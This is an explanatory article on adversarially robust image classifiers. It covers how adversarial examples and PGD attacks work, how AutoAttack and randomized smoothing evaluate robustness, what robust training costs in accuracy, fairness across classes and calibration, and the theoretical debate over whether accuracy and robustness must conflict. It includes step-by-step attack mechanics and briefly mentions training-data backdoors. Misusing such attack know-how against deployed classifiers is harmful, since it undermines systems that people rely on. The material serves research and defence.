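# Why adversarially robust models can be more fragile than standard models when data change, and what robustness costs

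## What adversarial training does, and which changes "fragile" refers to

Adversarial training teaches a classifier, most often an image classifier, to keep its prediction the same when an input is changed slightly in a way designed to cause an error. Researchers developed it to counter adversarial examples, which are inputs that a classifier gets wrong even though they differ only slightly from ones it gets right. A model trained this way is called robust, while a standard model is trained only on unaltered examples. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) explain in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that adversarial training takes longer than standard training, may require more data, and can lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Robust models are also suspected of being more fragile, meaning that they suffer more than standard models when the training data change or when the inputs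 they are later given change. This claim can't be tested without specifying which change is meant.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy showed that an attacker can produce such inputs with little computation. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, they changed every pixel by 0.25 in the direction that raised the network's loss, which measures how wrong its output is. The network then misclassified 89.4% of the digits.

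An attacker who could change an image without limit could turn a 3 into a 7, and the correct label would then change too. Attacks are therefore restricted by a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. The usual ℓ∞ budget limits each coordinate separately, so with ε = 8/255 no pixel value may move by more than 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. An ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can concentrate it in a few pixels or spread it over many. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, fixed the ℓ∞ budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour images in ten classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes). Changes this small should not alter the correct label.

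A linear classifier shows why such small changes are enough. It multiplies each input coordinate by a weight and adds the results to get a score. A positive score means class A, and a negative one means class B. With weights w = (2, −1, 0.5), an input x = (0.4, 0.1, 0.2) from class A has a score of 0.8 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8.

An attacker who can change each coordinate by at most ε lowers the first and third, which have positive weights, and raises the second, which has a negative weight. Each change lowers the score, so the total drop is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or 3.5ε. With ε = 0.1, the score falls from 0.8 to 0.45 and the prediction stays the same. With ε = 0.3, it falls to −0.25 and the prediction changes to B. The score reaches zero at ε = 0.8 / 3.5, or about 0.23.

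A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates rather than three, and the attacker's gain grows with each one while the change to any single pixel stays at ε. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because the contributions from different coordinates mostly cancel. If all weights have the same magnitude, the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of coordinates, so with 3,072 coordinates it is about 55 times smaller than the worst case. As a result, networks that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on digits with random noise added still failed on 86% to 90% of adversarial examples. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error to 17.9%.

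Deep networks are not linear, and current evidence does not support the claim by Goodfellow's group that linearity is the primary cause of their weakness. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption on networks made of many linear pieces joined together. It found that an image and its adversarial version lie on different pieces, and that the network is markedly less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. The sum of absolute weights, which is exact for a linear model, is therefore only a local approximation for a deep network, where the gradient of the loss replaces w and changes as the input moves. An attack on a deep network works better if it takes several short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

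### One step of adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method the form most later work uses. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

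Here x is an input, y its correct label and δ the attacker's change. The attacker sees the current weights and picks the most damaging δ within the budget (the inner maximum). The trainer then picks weights that do well against that δ (the outer minimum).

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training approximates the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). In the version Mądry's group used on CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255 and ε = 8, one training step runs as follows.

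1. Draw a batch of images, and shift each to a random starting point within 8 levels of the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move each pixel by 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project: pull any pixel that has strayed more than 8 levels from its original value back to the limit.
4. Repeat the move and the projection until there have been seven moves.
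5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, at the altered images and with the original labels, and update the weights as in ordinary training.

The attack adds seven forward and backward passes through the network to the one that standard training needs, so each update takes roughly eight times the computation. The next time an image is used, the weights have changed and the attack starts again from scratch.

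Step 5 relies on a result from optimization called Danskin's theorem. Under its conditions, the ordinary weight gradient at a true worst-case input also gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues concede that these conditions do not strictly hold, because their networks are not differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima. They defend the step with experiments. When they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, it reached many different maxima with nearly the same loss. The worst-case loss also fell steadily during training.

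The strength of the inner attack matters a lot. When the same group trained networks at these budgets with a single large step instead of PGD, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of examples this weak attack produced and showed no resistance to PGD.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test examples that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Mądry's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after standard training. Its robust accuracy was 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack.

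Robust accuracy is measured under a stated attack because the ideal measure, counting the examples on which no allowed change alters the model's answer, is intractable in general, as Croce and colleagues note. An attack may fail only because it missed a change that would have altered the answer. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper bound, and a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is.

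PGD greatly overestimates the robustness of some models. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced this to its fixed step size, which suits some networks and not others, and to its usual loss, cross-entropy. When a network gives its answer a probability very close to 1, the gradient of cross-entropy rounds to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any predictions, so a model can look robust only because its scores are large.

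Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and counts the model as failing on an example if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that doesn't change when the model's outputs are rescaled. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. The fourth tries random changes and uses the model's output scores instead of gradients. None of the four needs tuning, which removes the temptation to choose settings that weaken the attack. Among 49 published models, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was more than 10 points below the published figure for 13 and more than 30 points below for 8. One model's accuracy was 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack and 0.00% under the attack with the other loss. Mądry's network held up well by comparison, with 44.04% against a reported 47.04%.

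AutoAttack is still the standard test of robustness. Bunzel (2026) uses it in *VanillaBench* to compare 186 robust models with standard models of matched architecture, and finds mean losses in clean accuracy of between 3.5 and 17.5 points. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in that comparison has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. But Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test, and it is poorly suited to some defences, which need attacks written for them. These include models with random components, zero gradients or an optimization loop inside the prediction, which RobustBench excludes because these features can obstruct a standard attack without making the model any safer.

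### Randomized smoothing

The main alternative to adversarial training replaces "no attack we tried succeeded" with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any classifier, feed it many copies of the input with random Gaussian noise added, and return the class that wins the vote. If the winning class has probability p_A under the noise, the runner-up has p_B, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, then no change with Euclidean length below

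R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the vote, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1 the radius is 0.64. The reason is that two nearby inputs have heavily overlapping clouds of noisy copies, so a lopsided vote at one cannot reverse at the other.

The probabilities have to be estimated by sampling, so each prediction takes a lot of computation and each certificate has a small, preset chance of being wrong. Adding more noise allows larger changes to be certified but lowers clean accuracy. On ImageNet, σ = 0.25 gave 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. At σ = 1, certified accuracy was 12% at radius 3, but clean accuracy fell to 44%. The formula covers Euclidean changes, so its figures can't be compared directly with robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget.

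### Five changes outside the perturbation budget

In the min-max formula, the attacker controls only δ, while the training set, the weights and the source of future inputs stay fixed. A smoothing certificate likewise covers only changes to the input. Resistance to input changes at test time therefore doesn't imply that a model will be more or less stable when the training set, the weights or the source of inputs changes. Only separate theory or measurement can establish that. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) makes this point about attacks on the training data, and it also holds for changes without an attacker.

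Suppose first that one training example disappears, say because a person withdraws a record, and the developer trains again. Robust accuracy describes one finished model, whereas dependence on a record describes the procedure that made it. Imagine a procedure that returns the weights (2, −1, 0.5) whatever the data, and another that returns them only if a certain record is present and reverses every sign if it is not. On the full training set the two yield the same classifier, with the same robust accuracy, yet the second hangs on a single record. The fragility claim is that removing one example changes more predictions after adversarial training than after standard training. (Theorists usually study a neighbouring quantity, uniform stability, which concerns the loss.)

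The training set can also change as a whole, through mislabelling, a new image supplier, or tampering. Zhao gives the example of a backdoor, a pattern planted in the training images so that the classifier gives a wrong answer when the pattern appears later. Adversarial training may make the classifier resist small changes to each input without detecting the backdoor. The claim to test is that the same alteration to the training set harms an adversarially trained model more than a standard one.

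Weights change when an engineer rounds them to fit a smaller chip, or when hardware introduces errors. The linear example shows that robustness to input changes has little to do with robustness to weight changes. Dividing all three weights by ten changes neither the predictions nor the tipping point of 0.23 for input changes. But an error of up to γ in each weight can lower the score by as much as γ times the sum of the absolute inputs, and that sum is 0.7. The original classifier therefore tolerates errors up to about 1.14 per weight, and the shrunken one only 0.11. The claim about weight changes is that a change of a given size, relative to the weights themselves, raises the loss more in a robust model than in a standard one.

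Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, called drift when it builds up over time. Fog, a new camera or a different hospital changes images by far more than 8/255 per pixel, but these changes aren't designed to fool the model. Croce and colleagues therefore score natural corruptions such as these by average accuracy, on a separate leaderboard. A robust model is more fragile in this sense if its accuracy falls further than a standard model's on the same shifted data.

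Finally, the developer may update the model by training it further on new examples or by replacing it. An update can introduce new errors without changing overall accuracy. If the old and new models are each right on 90% of cases but wrong on entirely different ones, then 10% of cases are negative flips, which the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. According to the fragility claim, the same update produces more negative flips in a robust model than in a standard one. A robust model can also lose its resistance to attack when it is updated.

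A loss of robust accuracy can make a comparison with standard models misleading, because a standard model has hardly any robust accuracy to lose. The accuracy of Mądry's standard MNIST network fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under a single-step attack. If an update lowers a robust model's robust accuracy from 45% to 30%, the model has lost some of its protection, which matters to whoever relies on it, but it still resists attack better than a standard model would. To show that robust models are more fragile, a study has to compare something both kinds of model have, such as clean accuracy or the share of predictions that change.

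## Measuring what robustness costs

Measuring the accuracy lost to robust training requires a standard model's clean accuracy as well as the robust model's. If a robust model classifies 84% of unaltered images correctly, a standard model might have reached 86% or 94%, and Bunzel notes that these two cases lead to very different deployment decisions. Papers on robust training usually compare a new model only with earlier robust models, so readers have to look up the standard model's accuracy themselves.

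A fair comparison matches the robust model with a standard model of the same architecture, trained on the same data at about the same time, and measures robust accuracy with the same standardized attack. Without these controls, a difference in accuracy could come from something other than adversarial training. Larger networks and extra images raise clean accuracy under either kind of training, and training recipes improve over the years. For example, the best standard accuracy on ImageNet rose from 80.62% in 2018 to 91.00% in 2022.

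### The gap to standard models

Bunzel's VanillaBench, from July 2026, compares each robust model's clean accuracy with several standard references, including the best standard model on public leaderboards and a standard model with the same architecture. Each row below is one RobustBench track, meaning a dataset with a fixed perturbation budget.

| Track | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap to best standard model | Mean gap to exact architecture match |
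|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.71 points | 4.04 points (9 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.01 points | 7.92 points (41 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.88 points | 8.52 points (30 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.47 points | 13.96 points (10 models) |

The last column is the best estimate of how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training itself, about 4 to 14 points. The gap to the best standard model is larger because it also includes differences in architecture and training data. On ImageNet, the most accurate robust model is 9.52 points behind the best standard model but only 1.02 points behind the median of the standard models listed as using no extra data. Even that label is unreliable, since the top model on the list is CoCa, an image-and-text model whose developers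 trained it on far more than ImageNet. Matching by year changes the gaps very little, since the best standard models date from 2019 and 2020 on the CIFAR datasets and from 2022 on ImageNet.

Bunzel found an architecture match for 184 of the 186 models, but 94 of these matches are proxies, related architectures used where the model's own has no published standard accuracy. The CIFAR-100 proxy figures appear to contain an error. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has 75.13% clean accuracy, which Bunzel reports as 20.21 points below its proxy. That implies a standard accuracy of 95.34%, the same figure he gives for that proxy on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. Another model's gap of 34.48 points, the largest on the CIFAR-100 track, implies the same baseline. Bunzel probably used a CIFAR-10 figure in the CIFAR-100 comparison, so the track's mean gap of 17.47 points with proxies included is likely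 too high.

The exact matches have a different weakness, because they match the architecture but not the training data. RobustBench lists two CIFAR-10 models trained with the same method. One, a 28-layer network, used 20 million additional synthetic images and reached 92.16% clean and 67.73% robust accuracy. The other, a 34-layer network of the same width, used none and reached 85.31% and 57.09%. Comparing the first model with a standard network trained only on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 images would understate the clean accuracy lost to robust training.

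Some of VanillaBench's figure captions also contradict its tables. One caption gives every robust CIFAR-10 model a clean accuracy of 64% or less, but the mean in the tables is 87.49%. The tables are more reliable here because they match the leaderboard.

### The most robust and the most accurate robust models

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in VanillaBench, with 75.28% robust accuracy, uses MeanSparse. This technique takes an already trained robust network and adds an operation that suppresses small variations in its internal features. The operation also makes the network's gradients less useful to AutoAttack. An adaptive attack that replaces the operation with a smoother function when computing gradients lowers the model's robust accuracy to 73.10%.

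RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has produced, so MeanSparse is now second on CIFAR-10. The leader, a network by Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million synthetic images, has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. MeanSparse is this same network with an added operation. Its apparent gain of 1.57 points under AutoAttack becomes a loss of 0.61 points under the stronger attack. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, MeanSparse also falls from 44.78% to 42.25%, below the 42.66% of the network it modifies.

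In April 2026, neither leaderboard had an entry newer than 2024, so the top-ranked model may not be the best available. VanillaBench's ImageNet track is certainly incomplete. Its most robust model has 62.12% robust accuracy, whereas *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% under AutoAttack for a model with a billion parameters.

Bunzel names MixedNUTS as the CIFAR-10 model with the smallest gap in clean accuracy to the best standard model, 4.27 points. MixedNUTS combines the outputs of a standard network and a robust one without training either further. According to RobustBench, its clean accuracy is 95.19%, which makes the gap 4.31 points. A closely related ensemble has the 4.27-point gap, with a clean accuracy of 95.23%. MixedNUTS has higher robust accuracy than that ensemble, 69.71% compared with 68.06%.

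Mixing helps much more on CIFAR-100, the harder dataset. MixedNUTS has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy there, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the leading single network, which has the same architecture as the robust half of MixedNUTS. Mixing therefore gains almost 8 points of clean accuracy and loses less than 1 point of robust accuracy, but it requires running a second network for every prediction.

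### Unequal losses across classes

An average gap can hide much larger losses in particular classes. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10, once with standard training and once with PGD adversarial training at 8/255. Every class has the same number of training images. The table gives error rates for the two hardest and the two easiest classes.

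| Class | Standard model, clean error | Robust model, clean error | Robust model, error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

The standard model fails on every attacked image in all four classes. Adversarial training protects only 17.3% of cat images from attack and adds 23.5 percentage points of clean error. For cars, it protects 65.7% and adds 4.3 points. Clean error roughly triples for both classes, so the relative increase is more even.

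Standard models also show a disparity between classes, although Xu and colleagues describe it as absent from them. Their own standard network makes six times as many errors on cats as on cars. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) also found a clear gap between classes after standard training, and adversarial training widened it.

The wider gap might simply follow from lower average accuracy. To test this, Xu and colleagues analysed a simplified problem with two classes, one more spread out than the other. In a one-dimensional version, the easy class has a normal distribution with mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and the hard class has one with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. A boundary at −0.34 gives the fewest errors on clean data, misclassifying 4.9% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard class.

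If an attacker can move every point by up to 1 towards the other class, the trainer has to place the boundary as if the means were −1 and 1, which puts it at 0.24. On unaltered data, the easy class's error falls to 1.3% and the hard class's rises to 18.9%, while the average rises only from 8.5% to 10.1%. The boundary moves away from the easy class because that class is tightly packed, so an attacker could push many of its points across a nearby boundary. Adversarial training can therefore widen the accuracy gap between classes with little change in the average. This simplified problem does not fully explain the CIFAR-10 result, because the easy classes lose accuracy there too.

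Xu and colleagues propose limiting how far each class's error may exceed the average, and giving more weight during training to classes that break the limit. *GF-Score* (2026) lists several later methods with the same aim, including one that adapts the attack strength to each class.

Croce and colleagues found that robust models with higher robust accuracy generally had less disparity between classes. They measured disparity as the standard deviation of the classes' robust accuracies divided by their average. This measure falls when the average rises, even if the gap in percentage points stays the same, so the finding does not show that the weakest classes are closer to the others.

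Randomized smoothing has a similar problem. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with noise and then smoothed them with the same amount. At σ = 0.12, accuracy ranged from 67.8% in the worst class to 93.4% in the best. At σ = 1, it ranged from 20.8% to 72.8%. They argue that smoothing shrinks the region of inputs assigned to a class when other classes surround it. Noise pushes many copies of an input near the region's edge outside it, so the class loses votes there. More noise shrinks the region further.

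The average certified radius can grow even as accuracy falls if it includes only correctly classified images. Measured this way, it rose from 0.34 to 1.07 as the noise level σ increased from 0.12 to 1. When Mohapatra and colleagues counted misclassified images as having a radius of zero, the average peaked at 0.51 at σ = 0.5 and fell with more noise.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so predictions made with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. Calibration matters when a system acts on that confidence, for example by sending uncertain cases to a person. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy across groups, weighted by group size.

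Croce and colleagues found that most ℓ∞-robust models on CIFAR-10 are underconfident, meaning they are right more often than their predicted probabilities indicate. Their calibration error averaged 21%, compared with 4% for the standard model, and reached 70% in one case. A system that used such a model and referred uncertain cases to a person would refer far too many. The problem depends on the type of budget, as ℓ2-robust models could be better calibrated than the standard model before any correction.

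The usual correction, temperature rescaling, divides a model's output scores by one number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes give the first class a probability of 67%. With a temperature of 0.5, the scores become 4, 2 and 0, and the probability rises to 87%. Croce and colleagues chose the temperature that minimized each model's calibration error, and for most robust models it was below 1. Rescaling removed much, but not all, of the difference between robust and standard models.

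Rescaling the scores with a temperature cannot recover lost accuracy, because it leaves their order unchanged and so changes no predictions. It also applies the same temperature to every input, so it cannot correct a model that is underconfident on one class and overconfident on another. A temperature below 1 enlarges the scores, which can weaken cross-entropy attacks, so robustness tests should use the original scores.

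Privacy may be a further cost, but Croce and colleagues found no consistent increase in how much robust models leak about their training data.

### Training computation

Each training update with seven-step PGD takes about eight times as much computation as a standard update, and the most robust models also use larger networks and far more images. Bartoldson's network used 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of CIFAR-10's training set. Wang's billion-parameter model used a billion images. To keep the computation manageable, its training began with a less compute-intensive stage, followed by a shorter stage of intensive adversarial training.

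Some methods need less computation, but they give less protection. RobustBench marks several entries as fast adversarial training. One of them, an 18-layer network, has 83.34% clean and 43.21% robust accuracy, close to the 44.04% robust accuracy of Mądry's much larger network. Another 18-layer network, trained without extra data by a later method not designed mainly for speed, has 85.71% clean and 52.48% robust accuracy.

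Most of this extra computation happens during training. An adversarially trained network classifies an image as quickly as a standard network of the same architecture, whereas ensembles and randomized smoothing add computation to every prediction. However, the developer has to repeat the extra training computation each time they retrain the model.

### The share of attacks at which robustness pays

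Whether a robust model's lower clean accuracy is worth accepting depends on how many of its inputs an attacker has altered. RobustBench lists a standard and a robust CIFAR-10 model with the same 28-layer architecture. The standard model has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The robust model, trained with 20 million synthetic images, has 92.44% clean accuracy and 67.31% robust accuracy.

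Let q be the share of inputs that are attacked. The expected error rates, in percent, are

standard model: (1 − q) × 5.22 + q × 100

robust model: (1 − q) × 7.56 + q × 32.69

On unattacked inputs the robust model loses 2.34 points, and on attacked inputs it gains 67.31. The two models make equally many errors when (1 − q) × 2.34 = q × 67.31. In general, if c is the loss in clean accuracy and r the gain in robust accuracy, the break-even share is

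q* = c / (c + r)

Here q* is 2.34 / 69.65, or 3.4%. If 1% of inputs are attacked, the standard model gets 6.2% of all inputs wrong and the robust model 7.8%. If 10% are attacked, the standard model gets 14.7% wrong and the robust model 10.1%.

The break-even share depends on the baseline. Bunzel uses 96.0% as the standard accuracy of the same architecture, which raises the share to 5.0%. VanillaBench's average figures for ImageNet, a loss of 8.52 points and a gain of 46.69, give a share of 15.4%, assuming the standard models have no robust accuracy.

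These calculations assume that every attacker knows the model's weights and attacks as effectively as AutoAttack. If weaker attackers left the standard model correct on 50% of attacked inputs and the robust model correct on 80%, the gain would be 30 points, and the break-even share for the CIFAR-10 pair would rise from 3.4% to 7.2%. A standard model that is easy to fool could also attract more attacks than the developer expected.

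The break-even share also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If an error on an attacked input does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, r counts ten times as much and the break-even share for the same pair falls to about 0.35%. This could apply to a filter for malicious files, where a successful attack lets in harmful software and an ordinary error usually causes only a delay.

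The break-even share also differs greatly between classes. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the robust model makes fewer errors than the standard model on cars once attackers alter more than 6% of the car images, but on cats only once they alter more than 58% of the cat images.

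## Why accuracy and robustness can conflict, and what reduces the conflict

The accuracy lost to robust training could come from the classification task itself or from the way developers train. Better methods or more data might recover the loss if training is the cause, but no future method will if the task is. Researchers have a proof supporting each explanation and disagree about which one fits image classification.

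### A task on which no classifier is both accurate and robust

Tsipras and colleagues built a simple task in which the conflict is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example has one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each weak feature comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

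With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained for clean accuracy will rely on this average, because the strong feature is right only 95% of the time.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06. Moving each weak feature by 0.06 against the label shifts its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the average then gives the wrong answer 99.87% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign.

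The theorem covers every possible classifier for this task: if clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most δp/(1 − p). To derive it, let A be the classifier's error rate on unaltered examples whose strong feature is correct, and B its error rate on those whose strong feature is wrong. Its clean error is then

pA + (1 − p)B ≤ δ

Consider an attacked example with label +1 and a correct strong feature. Its strong feature is +1, but its weak features now follow the distribution of class −1. It looks exactly like an unaltered example of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier mistakes such examples for class +1 at rate B, so B is also the rate at which it gets the attacked example right. By the same reasoning, it gets attacked examples with a wrong strong feature right at rate A. (Both rates are averages over the two classes.) Robust accuracy under this attack is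 therefore

pB + (1 − p)A

The limit on clean error means that B is at most (δ − pA)/(1 − p). Substituting this gives

robust accuracy ≤ δp/(1 − p) − A × [p²/(1 − p) − (1 − p)]

The bracket is never negative when p is at least 0.5, so the largest possible value is δp/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy (δ = 0.01) can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. Raising its clean accuracy to 99% lowers its robust accuracy by at least 76 points. More training data would not help, because the limit holds even for someone who knows the distribution exactly.

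Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in real data by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while the robust one gave them none. Standard training restricted to the strongly related pixels also produced a robust classifier. These results support their explanation for linear models on an easy task.

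On CIFAR-10, a standard network had 92.2% clean accuracy, and adversarial training at budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 lowered this to 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6%. These results are consistent with the explanation that a larger budget lets an attacker reverse more features, which leaves the robust network fewer to use. But they do not rule out other explanations, because a larger budget also makes training harder in other ways.

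### TRADES and the weight β

Developers can choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors a classifier makes under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

A classifier's error under attack is the sum of its natural error and its boundary error. Natural error is the share of unaltered examples that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attacker can push across its decision boundary within the perturbation budget. This equation holds for any classifier and does not imply a conflict between accuracy and robustness, since both errors could be zero.

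Accuracy and robustness conflict when reducing boundary error raises natural error. Zhang's group gives an example in which inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1 and the correct label alternates between intervals of width ε. The classifier that follows the labels exactly has no natural error but 100% robust error, because an attacker can move every input into a neighbouring interval. A classifier that always gives the same answer has natural and robust errors of 50%.

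Their training method, TRADES, minimizes the average of

L(f(x), y) + β × max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′))

where f(x) is the network's output. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered example. The second compares the network's output on that example with its output on the altered version x′ that changes the output most. Adversarial training in its usual form compares the output on the altered example with the correct label and has no separate term for clean accuracy. In TRADES, a β near zero gives ordinary training. A very large β favours outputs that hardly vary with the input, and in the example with alternating labels it leads to the classifier that always gives the same answer.

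Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with several values of β (their paper writes it as 1/λ) and attacked it with 20-step PGD. In this table, the boundary error is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 8.69% | 64.78% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 12.99% | 42.33% |
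| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 16.18% | 34.15% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 18.28% | 31.08% |

As β rises, each additional point of robust accuracy requires giving up more clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.30 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.15 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 5.29 points and raises robust accuracy by only 5.96. By the break-even formula, the first increase raises overall accuracy if attackers alter more than 19% of inputs, and the second only if they alter more than 47%.

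On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point. The size of the conflict therefore depends heavily on the task.

### The case that the conflict is avoidable

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that image classes do not overlap in the way the Tsipras task requires. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes, which is the largest difference in any single pixel value. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the smallest such distance is 0.212, or about 54 of the 255 brightness steps. If an attacker can change each pixel value by at most 8 steps, moving the two closest images towards each other still leaves a gap of about 38 steps.

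The test images are at least as far from training images of other classes. The same holds for MNIST, a set of street-number photographs and a subset of ImageNet, excluding a few duplicate or very noisy images in the last two. In all four datasets, the smallest distance between images of different classes is more than twice the usual perturbation budget.

If every pair of examples from different classes is at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than r. Such a change leaves an example less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

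Yang's group concludes that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, an adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8% of its training images without an attack and 93.5% under attack. On test images, those figures fell to 83.5% and 43.5%. The network could evidently be both accurate and robust on the images it had learned from, but this did not carry over to new images. Without an attack, the standard network's accuracy was only 6.2 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 16.3 points for the adversarially trained network.

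They then added dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. With TRADES at β = 6, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely changed, from 84.5% to 84.7%, and robust accuracy rose from 48.6% to 52.3%. On the street-number images, with β = 3, clean accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Standard networks with dropout had clean accuracy of 93.9% on CIFAR-10 and 96.7% on the street-number images. Dropout therefore closed about half of the gap in clean accuracy on the street-number images, but very little of it on CIFAR-10, which is the harder dataset.

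### The premise that divides the two positions

The two proofs are compatible because they start from different premises. Tsipras and colleagues assume that no classifier for the task is both very accurate and robust, while Yang and colleagues assume that the classes are far enough apart for such a classifier to exist. Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict for a deployed model depends on which premise holds for the whole population of images it could receive.

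Measuring distances in a dataset cannot settle whether a classifier can be both accurate and robust. In a sample of 50,000 examples from the Tsipras task with d = 10,000, random variation across the features would put even the closest pair from opposite classes more than 4 apart in some feature, far beyond the budget of 0.06. The sample would pass the separation test, although the theorem rules out an accurate and robust classifier for the task. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, and that their conclusion extends to the population only if the samples represent it well.

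Human vision is better evidence that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, since people recognize objects accurately and small pixel changes do not mislead them. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use features that people ignore. They also concede that such a classifier might exist for a benchmark even though current models depend on fragile features.

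Even when an accurate and robust classifier exists, training may be unable to find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for a constructed family of tasks. Each task has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and one learning algorithm finds a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy on every task. But no learning algorithm reaches 51% robust accuracy on average across the family. High clean accuracy is easy because the sign of one feature always gives the label. A robust classifier has to use the other features, and their relationship to the label differs from task to task.

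This average includes tasks with entirely arbitrary rules. Natural images are presumably more regular, so the 51% limit does not apply to them directly. But the limit still means Yang's existence proof leaves open whether anyone could learn the classifier from a realistic amount of data.

### How correct extra examples can lower accuracy, and how unlabelled data help

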